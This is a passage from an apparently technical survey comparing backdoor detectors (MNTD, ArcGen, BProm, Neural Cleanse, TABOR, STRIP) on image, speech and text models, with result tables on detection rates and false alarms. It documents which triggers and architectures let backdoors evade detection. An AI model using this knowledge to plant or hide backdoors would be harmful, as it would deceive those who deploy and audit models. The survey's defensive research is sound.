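These results are encouraging because the attacks create backdoors differently from jumbo learning. But if the clean models in the Trojan Attack test had not gone through similar retraining, the meta-classifier might have detected traces of the retraining rather than the backdoor. This is plausible given the sensitivity to training that Qiu and colleagues found.

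MNTD also detected all-to-all backdoors, although every shadow model had a single target label.

### Substitute data

A defender with no data from the suspect model's training distribution can try a similar dataset. For MNIST, Xu and colleagues used USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, and enlarged its 16-by-16-pixel images to 28 by 28. For CIFAR-10, they picked ten classes from TinyImageNet by hand. TinyImageNet has no aeroplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels instead.

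The resulting shadow models classified 82% of MNIST digits and 34% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Detection on MNIST was about as good as with the original data. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 8.5 percentage points lower for square triggers and 1.7 points lower for whole-image triggers. However, the substitute classes matched the real ones fairly closely, and choosing such classes requires the defender to know what the labels mean.

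### Unfamiliar architectures

The tests so far use shadow models with the same architecture as the target. A customer who uses a model through a web service may not know its architecture, so Xu and colleagues ran a separate experiment with models that tell dogs from cats in ImageNet photographs. They trained the meta-classifier on five architectures and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each of the six was the test architecture once. The defender had 10% of the training data instead of 2%, because these networks are harder to train.

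| Architecture left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.84% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.03% |
| MobileNet v2 | 87.89% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.94% |

The ResNets and DenseNets had closely related architectures in the training set, but this gave no visible advantage. However, each AUC comes from only 16 clean and 16 Trojaned models, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points and the differences between the rows may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues trained only 64 shadow models per architecture and expect that more would improve the results.

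Kolouri and colleagues also reported that their patterns worked on other architectures, with some loss of sensitivity. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey from the same year (2020), accepted both findings.

Later tests were much less favourable. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained both detectors on three architectures and tested them on those and three others. The table gives the AUC for BadNets-style backdoors on GTSRB, including results for their own method, ArcGen.

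| Architecture | In the training set | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Yes | 96.8% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| SENet18 | Yes | 86.8% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 88.6% | 63.9% | 97.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 56.8% | 55.1% | 94.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 51.7% | 59.8% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 51.7% | 31.7% | 61.8% |

On new architectures, MNTD was little better than guessing. The choice of training architectures may explain why the dog-and-cat results were better. When Yang and colleagues replaced the simple network with MobileNetV2, so that all three training architectures were modern designs, MNTD's AUC on ShuffleNetV2 rose from 51.7% to 81.6%, which is within the range Xu and colleagues found. Its AUC on EfficientNetB0 was still only 68.0%.

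These experiments are also relevant to the problem of training length. Yang and colleagues gave the defender 45% of the data, so the shadow models were about as accurate as the target models. MNTD's AUC of 96.8% on the simple network suggests that it can detect backdoors in well-trained models if the shadow models are also well trained. On CIFAR-10, however, where clean models averaged 89% accuracy, MNTD's AUC was only 68% to 71%, even on the architectures it was trained on.

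### How ArcGen handles new architectures

Yang and colleagues found that a model's outputs on the queries depend strongly on its architecture. When they plotted the outputs, each architecture formed a separate cluster, and those from new architectures fell where the meta-classifier had no training examples. ArcGen is designed to remove this information about architecture from the outputs before they reach the meta-classifier.

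ArcGen passes the model's outputs through two extra alignment layers, which it trains together with the queries. Another network, the discriminator, is trained to identify the model's architecture from the result, while the alignment layers are trained to make it fail. ArcGen also applies a penalty when two shadow models with the same backdoor but different architectures produce different results. During training, it switches off random weights in the shadow models to imitate a wider range of architectures.

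Across all six architectures on GTSRB, ArcGen's AUC was 87.0%, compared with 74.6% for MNTD. Without the two training penalties, ArcGen's AUC dropped to 73.6%. When Yang and colleagues moved the extra layers into the classifier, so that the penalties applied to the raw answers, it fell to 53.8%.

Another test covered a defender who gets the classes wrong: the shadow models learned ten ImageNet classes, and the suspect models learned ten others. For BadNets-style backdoors in five new architectures, MNTD's AUC was between 57% and 76%, and ArcGen's between 73% and 83%.

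ArcGen's classifier still works only on networks with the same number of labels as those it was trained on. Ten queries produce 100 numbers from a ten-label network but 430 from a 43-label traffic-sign network, so a classifier built for one can't take the other's outputs as input. Training the 1,536 shadow models for one dataset took 48 hours on eight RTX 4090 graphics processors. Retraining alone isn't enough to move to another kind of data. Reese and colleagues report that in the US research programme on Trojan detection, techniques that worked for images often failed for language, and adapting them required significant work.

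### Using fewer shadow models

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shadow models and the meta-classifier but replaces the ten queries with a small learning task. Its method, BProm, uses a technique called visual prompting. It takes images from an unrelated dataset, surrounds each with a border of adjustable pixels, and tunes the border to make the suspect model classify the images as accurately as possible. A backdoored model should adapt poorly, because the target label's region touches the regions of all the other labels and distorts how the model divides the inputs. The meta-classifier then classifies the model from its outputs on the bordered images.

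BProm needs about 20 shadow models, and the Trojaned ones can all have the same type of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 100% for each of eight attacks, with 30 clean and 30 Trojaned test models. The AUC was also 100% when the shadow models were ResNet18 networks and the suspect models were MobileNetV2 networks. Huang and colleagues compare this with AUCs of 92% and 95.5% for MNTD, but those figures match the ones that Xu and colleagues published for a much smaller network, so the results aren't directly comparable.

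The perfect scores also depend on the attack settings. When the attacker blended a faint picture into 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the trigger still worked 99.6% of the time, but BProm's AUC fell to 60.7%. Huang and colleagues say BProm also performs poorly on all-to-all backdoors. BProm needs many more queries than MNTD because the defender has to tune the border on the suspect model itself, by trial and error, without gradients.

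## How do detection rates compare on image classifiers?

Researchers report error rates per image for STRIP, a verdict on each model for Neural Cleanse and TABOR, and an AUC over hundreds of models for MNTD. A false acceptance rate of 1% and an AUC of 99% therefore don't show which detector is better. A fair comparison requires running all four on the same networks and converting STRIP's per-image scores into a verdict on each model.

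None of the research groups discussed below compared detection rates for all four methods. Xu and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse, STRIP and MNTD, as did Zhang, Bai and colleagues in *BARBIE*, a 2025 paper about their own detector. Pang, Zhang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, TABOR and STRIP in *TrojanZoo* (2020). None of them tested TABOR and MNTD in the same experiment, so any ranking of those two rests on indirect evidence.

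### MNTD against Neural Cleanse and STRIP

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues trained 256 clean models and 256 Trojaned models per kind of trigger. The small triggers were opaque squares, and the whole-image triggers were faint random patterns. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | MNIST, small trigger | MNIST, whole-image trigger | CIFAR-10, small trigger | CIFAR-10, whole-image trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
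| Neural Cleanse | 92.4% | 89.9% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| STRIP | 85.1% | 66.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| MNTD | 99.8% | 99.99% | 92.0% | 95.5% |

MNTD had the highest AUC in every column. Neural Cleanse beat STRIP on MNIST, but its AUC of 53.7% on CIFAR-10 was little better than guessing. With 256 Trojaned and 256 clean models, an AUC near 50% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the CIFAR-10 result.

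Neural Cleanse may have detected fewer backdoors on CIFAR-10 because the models were inaccurate, with even the clean ones reaching only about 61%. If a network misclassifies many ordinary images, small changes to those images may be enough to make it assign them a clean label, so the backdoor's shortcut would stand out less. But Neural Cleanse did not fail on every CIFAR-10 backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' tests, its AUC on latent attacks was 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and 95.0% on MNIST. On the Trojan Attack, its AUC was 53.1% on CIFAR-10 and no better than chance on MNIST.

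The design of the test favoured MNTD. Xu and colleagues sampled the attackers' triggers with almost the same random procedure they used for the triggers in the shadow models. They excluded exact duplicates, but the meta-classifier had still trained on thousands of very similar backdoors, while Neural Cleanse and STRIP had no such training. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the other methods, because only the code for Neural Cleanse was public at the time. The comparison did not include TABOR.

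### Turning STRIP into a model-level detector

Xu and colleagues adapted STRIP to test whole models by averaging its entropy score over every image in the suspect model's training set. A Trojaned model should have a lower average because its training set includes triggered images. This method gives STRIP the poisoned data, which a customer doesn't have, but makes poor use of it.

Suppose 5% of the training images carry the trigger and all of them score zero. If the clean images average 0.97 bits, as in one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the overall average falls only to 0.92. In another of their CIFAR-10 networks, the clean images averaged 1.11 bits. The difference between two networks' clean-image averages can therefore be larger than the drop caused by the trigger, even when STRIP perfectly separates triggered images from clean ones.

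Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to STRIP, which its designers never meant to be used to judge whole models. The AUC of 85.6% on small CIFAR-10 triggers measures the performance of this averaging procedure, so it can't be compared directly with the FAR of 0% that Gao and colleagues reported for single images.

### Time per model

Xu and colleagues also timed the methods on MNIST models with small triggers, using one Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card.

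| Detector | Time to test one model | Preparation for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57 seconds | None |
| STRIP, averaged over the training set | 738 seconds | None |
| MNTD | 2.6 milliseconds | About 14 hours |

Before it can check any model, MNTD trains 4,096 shadow models at about 12 seconds each, then spends 125 seconds on the meta-classifier. It takes less total time than Neural Cleanse only after checking about 860 suspect models for the same task. With 256 shadow models, which gave good results in a separate test, the preparation would take less than an hour, and MNTD would be faster overall after about 56 suspect models. A website that distributes models might check that many for one task, but an ordinary customer would not.

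Qiu and colleagues object that a customer could train a full-sized ResNet50 in about an hour, much less time than it takes to train MNTD's shadow models. This is a good argument against MNTD for customers who outsource training only to save computing time, but it doesn't apply to those who lack the data to train a good model.

The STRIP figure is also misleading because people would use STRIP to check each image as it arrives. Pang and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds per input on a Quadro RTX 6000. On the same card, Neural Cleanse took about 30 minutes per model and TABOR about 70. Neural Cleanse took only 57 seconds on a small MNIST network, so timings from a network that small are a poor guide for larger ones.

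### TABOR's lead disappears in an independent test

*TrojanZoo* is a software platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions. Pang and colleagues left MNTD out, listing it among work that appeared while they were building the platform. Their main tests used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of about 95%, far above the 61% in the MNTD comparison. For each attack, they trained ten Trojaned models and drew 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model.

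The table shows the average anomaly index of the target label for Neural Cleanse and TABOR. An index above 2 counts as a detection. The last column gives the share of triggered images that STRIP caught at a stated false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse index | TABOR index | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.26 | 7% |
| Trojan Attack | 2.69 | 2.49 | 13% |
| Trigger that looks like a reflection | 2.48 | 2.32 | 34% |
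| Trigger in a random position | 2.44 | 2.15 | 27% |
| Latent attack | 2.12 | 2.01 | 91% |
| Extra module added to the network | 0.04 | 0.89 | 10% |
| Triggered images disguised inside the network | 2.67 | 2.44 | 7% |
| Trigger and network optimised together | 1.66 | 1.89 | 99% |

On average, Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected the same six attacks and missed the same two. TABOR's index was higher for three attacks and lower for five. The 2020 TABOR paper reported very different results, with TABOR detecting all 100 Trojaned networks and Neural Cleanse only 54.

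The averages also don't show failures on individual networks. For the latent attack, TABOR's index averaged 2.01, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If that is the spread between networks, about half of them fell below the threshold.

Pang and colleagues' implementation may have lost part of TABOR's advantage. They describe TABOR as Neural Cleanse with an added penalty on the search. If they compared the labels by trigger size alone, they left out TABOR's own score, which produced most of its extra detections in the 2020 paper. They also switched off the penalty for covering the object, although Guo and colleagues had already given it very little weight. Neural Cleanse may also have worked better here than in Guo and colleagues' tests, where its search seemed to stop at oversized triggers.

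Overall, TABOR did not recover the triggers more accurately than Neural Cleanse either. Pang and colleagues measured the overlap between the real and reconstructed masks by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in either. For BadNets, the overlap was 0.70 with TABOR and 0.55 with Neural Cleanse, while for the Trojan Attack it was 0.42 and 0.70. The two methods tied for four other attacks.

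Pang and colleagues give no anomaly indices for clean networks, which makes these results hard to interpret. An average of 3.08 on Trojaned networks is strong evidence that detection works if clean networks rarely exceed 2, but much weaker evidence if they often reach 3.

STRIP's results are even further from the original ones. It caught only 7% of images with a BadNets trigger, whereas Gao and colleagues missed none on CIFAR-10. Its false-alarm rate also appears to be higher than stated. For BadNets, Pang and colleagues report that 41% of the flagged images carried a trigger. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, STRIP must have flagged about 10% of the clean ones, compared with 7% of the triggered ones.

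STRIP may have failed on the plain 3-by-3-pixel square because the network learned that trigger from only 1% of its training data, and its effect may be too weak to dominate a blend in which the trigger has half its original strength. STRIP succeeded on the latent attack and on the one that optimises trigger and network together. In both, the attacker adjusts the trigger's pattern to affect the network as strongly as possible, so the trigger can dominate the blend even at half strength.

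### Neural Cleanse on deep networks

Qiu and colleagues used an all-to-one backdoor with a plain white trigger covering 3.5% of the image, which Neural Cleanse should find easily. To vary the network, they trained one clean and one Trojaned version of each of four architectures, with 19 to 152 layers, for both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Every trigger worked on more than 99% of images.

| Architecture | Layers | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
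|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | Both verdicts correct | Flagged both models |
| ResNet101 | 101 | Passed both models | Flagged both models |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | Passed both models | Passed both models |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | Passed both models | Passed both models |

Neural Cleanse detected three of the eight Trojaned networks and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean ones. It distinguished the clean network from the Trojaned one in only one pair. Both false alarms were on GTSRB, where Guo and colleagues had also seen it flag a clean network.

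As the networks became deeper, the reconstructed triggers looked less like the white patch and more like features of the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deep networks represent images more abstractly, which makes the search harder. The experiment used only one network of each kind per setting, so it can't give a reliable detection rate, but it shows that detection can fail even when the trigger is small and simple.

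Qiu and colleagues nevertheless rank Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three model-level detectors they examined and MNTD as the least, the reverse of the order in the MNTD paper. They rank MNTD last because it is sensitive to training. Besides the number of epochs, they varied the batch size, the number of images the network processes between weight updates. Reducing it from 100 to 32 for the clean test models noticeably lowered the AUC, as did training those models on more data. Training the Trojaned models for one epoch instead of four cut the AUC for whole-image triggers to about 65%.

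A threshold taken from the shadow models can also be far too low for the fully trained VGG11 networks. On CIFAR-10, these thresholds were at most 0.03, while the median score was 46.83 for the clean networks and 45.18 for the Trojaned ones.

### A larger test with new thresholds

*BARBIE* contains the largest of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 clean models on each of four datasets and 200 Trojaned ones for each attack. They used a different architecture for each dataset, including ResNet-50 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

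Most of the existing detectors performed extremely poorly with the thresholds from their original papers. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 30% of the clean models and 30% of the Trojaned models to choose new thresholds that maximized detections while keeping false alarms below 5%, then tested the detectors on the remaining models. This procedure helps the existing detectors, because a real customer has no collection of models known to contain the attacker's backdoor.

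Each cell in the table gives the share of Trojaned models detected, followed by the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

| Dataset and architecture | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-7 | Patch | 20.6% / 8.1% | 99.3% / 1.5% | 62.1% / 37.8% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | Blend | 55.3% / 6.0% | 0.5% / 4.8% | 49.4% / 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Patch | 8.2% / 5.3% | 97.9% / 4.5% | 40.8% / 58.9% |
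| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Blend | 18.0% / 7.4% | 94.8% / 5.2% | 43.1% / 56.2% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | Patch | 9.7% / 6.2% | 16.2% / 7.2% | 68.5% / 28.3% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | Blend | 32.9% / 7.7% | 9.8% / 5.0% | 74.6% / 23.8% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | Patch | 0.0% / 5.1% | 96.6% / 1.5% | 72.8% / 27.2% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | Blend | 3.7% / 5.9% | 97.7% / 2.7% | 72.2% / 27.9% |

STRIP detected at least 94.8% of the Trojaned models in five of the eight settings and at most 16.2% in the other three. Zhang and colleagues explain how they adapted two other input-level methods to judge whole models, but not how they adapted STRIP. If they combined scores from many images, that could explain the gap between the 97.9% here and the 7% in *TrojanZoo*. A shift in entropy too small to identify a single triggered image can become clear when averaged over thousands of images.

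Neural Cleanse did badly even on patch triggers, the kind it was built for. On GTSRB it detected none of the Trojaned models, although Wang and colleagues had used it to detect white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on that dataset. *BARBIE*'s own method, which examines the layers inside the network, detected all the models with patch triggers, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 3.7%. However, the same researchers designed the method and the test, as in the MNTD comparison.

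In nearly every row of the MNTD column, the detection and false-alarm rates add up to about 100%. This happens when a tester sets the threshold at the median score of equally many clean and Trojaned models, because the detector then flags exactly half of them. Zhang and colleagues probably kept this rule from the released MNTD code, so the detection rates of around 70% come with far more false alarms than were allowed in the other two columns. On CIFAR-10, MNTD flagged clean models more often than Trojaned ones, even though the shadow models had the same architecture as the suspect models.

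### The same task on a common scale

The studies disagree most clearly about small patches on CIFAR-10. Their results can be put on a common scale by assuming that a detector's scores for clean and Trojaned models follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Then:

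- The AUC is Φ(d/√2).
- The detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5% is Φ(d − 1.645).
- The detection rate with the median as the threshold is Φ(d/2).

For example, the AUC of 92.0% that Xu and colleagues report for MNTD gives d = 1.99 and a detection rate of Φ(0.34), or about 63%. MNTD would therefore miss more than a third of the Trojaned models despite its high AUC. The table applies the same calculation to the other results, except that the last column gives the measured rates for Neural Cleanse and STRIP, since their false-alarm rates were already close to 5%.

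| Detector | Detection rate at about 5% false alarms, from Xu and colleagues | The same, from Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 7% | 8% |
| STRIP | 44% | 98% |
| MNTD | 63% | 2% |

The two groups' results agree for Neural Cleanse but differ widely for the other two methods. The estimates are rough because real scores may not follow normal distributions, but no plausible correction would eliminate the gap between 63% and 2%.

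The agreement on Neural Cleanse also casts doubt on its index of 3.08 in *TrojanZoo*. At the usual threshold of 2, most of those networks would count as detected. But if clean networks also often exceed 2, a customer who wants few false alarms has to raise the threshold and will no longer detect many of the Trojaned networks.

### Why the order changes

A network's architecture affects each detector differently. Neural Cleanse fails when the architecture makes clean labels as easy to reach as the target, and MNTD's scores can all shift when its shadow models don't include the architecture being tested. *BARBIE* uses a different architecture for each dataset, so its results can't separate these effects from the influence of the data.

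How a network is trained affects detection rates even when the architecture stays the same. MNTD tends to give well-trained models high Trojan scores, and STRIP needs a trigger that still works when the input is blended with other images.

Changing a detector's threshold or settings can also reverse its verdict on the same model. Neither an AUC nor a test with refitted thresholds measures how well the detector would perform for a customer who uses the published default.

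Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found the same sensitivity across the field. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, mostly on methods that remove backdoors or filter the training data. They kept each method's default settings, which they admit may have understated some methods' performance. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

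Even repeating the same experiment could change the result. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most methods, but the attack success rate after the defence varied widely for more than half of them. A single run per setting, as in the deep-network test of Neural Cleanse, is therefore weak evidence of how often a method works.

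One study tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on ten Trojaned models. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks on several architectures and worked slightly better on ResNet18 than on the others. They missed Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels.

The review suggests that such weaknesses easily go unnoticed. About 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K. Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model, and only about 5% reported its running time. Abad and colleagues also found that researchers favour ResNets and the BadNets and Blend attacks, so a new method can look general after succeeding in a narrow range of conditions.

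Public contests reduce one source of bias because the entrants do not choose the test models. The contests of the US research programme TrojAI supplied more than 10,000 Trojaned models for images and text. However, Pang and colleagues point out that the organisers keep the attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of backdoor a detector misses. Reese and colleagues reported that trigger reconstruction did well in these contests. This supports the idea behind Neural Cleanse and TABOR, but the entrants developed it well beyond the 2019 versions.

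### How many alarms would be correct?

All of these tests use about as many Trojaned models as clean ones, or only Trojaned ones. In practice, Trojaned models are probably much rarer, which changes the meaning of an alarm. Suppose that 1% of the models on a download site are Trojaned, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models:

- 100 are Trojaned, and the detector flags 95 of them.
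- 9,900 are clean, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (about 16%) are correct. A pass is more informative because it lowers the risk that a model is Trojaned from 1% to about 0.05% (5 of the 9,410 models that pass).

These invented rates are better than most of the measured ones. *BARBIE* reports that MNTD had a detection rate of 72.8% and a false-alarm rate of 27.2% for patch triggers on GTSRB. At those rates, the detector would flag about 73 Trojaned models and 2,693 clean ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

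If a detector catches 95% of Trojaned models, its false-alarm rate would have to be below 1% for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Xu and colleagues tested 256 clean models per dataset and Zhang and colleagues 200, while the 2020 TABOR paper tested five in total.

A second detector could check the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag about 90 of the 95 Trojaned models and 25 of the 495 clean ones, so about 78% of the models flagged by both would be Trojaned. Neural Cleanse and TABOR would make a poor pair because they run similar searches, and a clean network with one unusually easy label could trigger false alarms in both.

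## Do the detectors work on speech?

A recording is a list of numbers, just as an image is, so all four methods could in principle run on sound. A one-second clip from Speech Commands contains 16,000 numbers that trace the sound wave. Most speech models first convert this waveform into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. The trigger can be a short burst of sound, a faint noise throughout the recording, or a change to the whole sound, such as an added echo.

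### What each method has to replace

For speech, Neural Cleanse needs a mask over moments in time instead of pixels. The size of a trigger depends on its length and strength. In a one-second clip, a 0.05-second burst that completely replaces the original sound has a norm of 800, and so does a noise mixed in at 5% throughout. A defender could also search for a pattern in the spectrogram, but the result may not match any real sound, because neighbouring columns of a spectrogram come from overlapping stretches of the recording.

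STRIP adds a second recording to the input instead of blending two images. For MNTD, the defender plants random stretches of noise in the shadow models instead of random squares, and the ten queries are artificial recordings.

TABOR would need the most changes:

- In a spectrogram, its smoothness penalty favours compact blocks over the thin line that a steady tone produces. A 6-by-6 block has a penalty of 24, while a tone covering 36 cells in one row has a penalty of 74.
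- The penalty for covering the object suits triggers in the corner of a picture. A burst of noise can easily overlap the spoken word, and silencing that stretch would remove part of the word.
- The final score counts only pattern values above zero, so it would ignore the negative half of a waveform.

There appears to be no published test of TABOR on sound. BackdoorMBTI, a toolkit for backdoor research, does not list TABOR among the supported methods on its *Defenses* page. The toolkit supports STRIP for audio, images and text, but Neural Cleanse and MNTD for images only. Xu and colleagues ran those two methods on speech, so the restriction is a limit of the software.

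### The test on ten spoken words

Xu and colleagues used ten words from the Speech Commands dataset, with 30,769 training recordings. The defender's 2% share is about 615 recordings. Each model converts the sound into a spectrogram with 40 frequency bands and passes it to an LSTM, a network that processes the spectrogram in time order and carries information from one step to the next.

The short triggers replaced 0.05 to 0.2 seconds of the recording with random noise. The blended triggers added noise to the full second, and the noise made up 5% to 20% of the mix. Both kinds worked on more than 98% of recordings. The table gives the AUC.

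| Detector | Short trigger | Blended trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| STRIP, averaged over the training set | 89.8% | 85.9% |
| MNTD without Trojaned shadow models | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| MNTD | 99.9% | 99.8% |

MNTD ranked almost every pair of models correctly, and a version hardened against informed attackers still reached 96.6% and 91.9%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Neural Cleanse would detect about 61% of the models with short triggers and 83% of those with blended triggers, under the normal approximation used for the image results.

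As on images, MNTD benefited from the similarity between the defender's triggers and the attacker's. Xu and colleagues also didn't test it on speech with the unfamiliar backdoors they tried on images. All-to-all backdoors rarely worked on speech, and the Trojan Attack and latent attacks usually had low success rates outside images. The results therefore don't show how MNTD would handle a tone, a piece of music or an echo. Liu and colleagues did get the Trojan Attack to work on a speech model, so a customer can't rule it out.

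MNTD's sensitivity to training could also affect its results on speech. The clean shadow models classified 66% of recordings correctly, compared with 83% for the clean target models.

### Why Neural Cleanse does better than on CIFAR-10

In the same study, Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference or say how they adapted the mask to audio, so any explanation is an inference.

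Trigger size is an unlikely cause. The short speech triggers cover 5% to 20% of a recording, while the CIFAR-10 squares cover at most 25 of 1,024 pixels, or 2.4%. Larger triggers should make the speech models harder for Neural Cleanse to detect, not easier.

The clean labels are a more likely cause, because it may be harder to make a speech network output them than it is with the inaccurate CIFAR-10 networks. A spoken word is a sequence of sounds, so a pattern that makes the network classify all other words as "stop" probably has to change much of the recording.

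The models' accuracy partly supports this explanation. Neural Cleanse did well on speech and MNIST, where the clean models were much more accurate than on CIFAR-10. But its AUC for blended triggers was higher on speech than on MNIST (96.7% vs. 89.9%), so accuracy can't be the only factor. Comparing the norms for the clean labels would test the explanation, but Xu and colleagues don't report them.

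### STRIP on spoken digits and text

Gao and colleagues' follow-up to STRIP, called STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio), checks individual recordings instead of whole models. They used recordings of the digits "zero" to "nine" from Speech Commands, with 11,360 for training and the remaining 9,467 for testing. The trigger was a random noise that lasted the full second of each recording.

Gao and colleagues mixed each input with 100 clean recordings, one at a time. They tested a one-dimensional convolutional network and a two-dimensional one that reads spectrograms. The table gives figures for all the triggered recordings that STRIP missed and, separately, for the missed recordings in which the trigger also worked.

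| FRR | 1D network, all missed | 1D network, missed and trigger worked | 2D network, all missed | 2D network, missed and trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 2.40% | 4.65% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 3.55% | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 7.10% | 5.35% | 7.80% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 9.85% | 8.05% | 9.35% | 9.25% |

The abstract gives an average FAR of 3.55% for audio, but this figure covers only the 1D network and excludes recordings whose trigger had failed. Including the 2D network's 5.45% would raise the average to 4.5%.

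Speech is harder for STRIP than the images in the same paper, possibly because the detection threshold is much lower. At an FRR of 1%, the threshold was 0.0184 bits for the 2D speech network and 0.2112 for a ResNet44 on CIFAR-10. Some clean recordings therefore produced very confident predictions even with another spoken digit overlaid, perhaps because one voice was much louder. With a threshold that low, as on MNIST, a single uncertain prediction can let a triggered input through.

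STRIP also worked on a model with separate half-second triggers for "zero" and "one". At an FRR of 3%, it missed 3.65% and 2.45% of the triggered recordings. With N reduced to 10, the check took 2.56 milliseconds, compared with 1.58 for a normal prediction.

For text, Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on consumer complaints in ten categories and on the film reviews, using ten trigger words at fixed positions. At a false rejection rate of 3%, STRIP missed 3.5% of triggered complaints on an LSTM and 0.15% on a convolutional network. At a false rejection rate of 1%, it missed 19.6% and 6.1% respectively. The abstract reports an average false acceptance rate of 1.1% for text, which matches the average of the film-review and convolutional-network results. Including the LSTM's 3.5% would raise it to 1.9%.

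### Newer tests on commands and speakers

If a second recording is added to the input without adjusting its loudness, a loud one can drown out the input and a quiet one hardly disturbs it. Xin and Lv (2026) scale each added recording to a tenth of the input's energy in *SpeechGuard*, a method first presented in 2024. They tested it on ten Speech Commands words and on AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits. The table gives the FAR at an FRR of 1%.

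| Dataset | Network | Random noise | Environmental noise | 6 kHz pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | Convolutional | 0% | 1.50% | 0.70% |
| Speech Commands | LSTM with attention | 2.90% | 16.10% | 9.95% |
| AudioMNIST | Convolutional | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| AudioMNIST | LSTM with attention | 5.85% | 11.40% | 7.30% |

The LSTM did worse in every comparison, although all the triggers worked more than 99% of the time. Xin and Lv did not run plain STRIP on the same models, so the results don't show whether the scaling helps. People can hear the 6 kHz pulse that Xin and Lv call ultrasonic, so the experiment does not test an inaudible trigger.

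Speaker recognition has more labels. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify 251 speakers and compared STRIP with their own detector on seven kinds of trigger. The AUC is for individual recordings, and the equal error rate is the FRR at the threshold where the FRR and FAR are equal.

| Trigger | STRIP's AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 0.12% |
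| Sine tone | 99.97% | 0.77% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 0.52% |
| Change of pitch and spectrum | 91.61% | 14.51% |
| Audio style effect | 88.42% | 18.97% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 76.56% | 29.67% |
| Echo of a particular room | 76.23% | 30.19% |

STRIP was nearly perfect at detecting the three triggers that are added sounds, which remain in the mix when the defender adds another voice. The other triggers transform the whole recording. The second voice hasn't been transformed in the same way, so mixing it in can weaken or hide the trigger. Wang, Chen and colleagues designed a detector to cover such cases, and its average AUC was 97.9%, compared with 90.4% for STRIP.

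Neural Cleanse has a similar difficulty with transformations. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a speaker model whose trigger delays some frequencies more than others. The true target's anomaly index was 1.71, below the threshold of 2. Several clean speakers had similar or higher values, so lowering the threshold would also have flagged them. Neural Cleanse may have failed because the change depends on the original recording, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. But *GDBACK* reports no comparison with a trigger that simply adds noise, which would show whether Neural Cleanse can detect any backdoor in this kind of model.

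### Full transcription

Most of this evidence comes from short recordings and models with ten labels, and the speaker models only identify people from a fixed set of 251. A transcription model outputs whole sentences from a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so Neural Cleanse has far more possible targets to check and STRIP has many predictions to score for each recording.

*GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) adapts both methods to a backdoor that replaces single words in a transcript. The trigger, a noise of about 0.4 seconds over one spoken word, makes the model write a word the attacker chose.

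To test Neural Cleanse, Nafez and colleagues picked a word in a clean recording and searched for the smallest change that would turn it into each of 20,000 English words. Across ten recordings, the attacker's word ranked 29th at best among the easiest to produce. They count this as a failure, but also report that the word appeared in the top 200, or the top 1%. The search seems to have picked up some trace of the backdoor, though not enough to identify the word.

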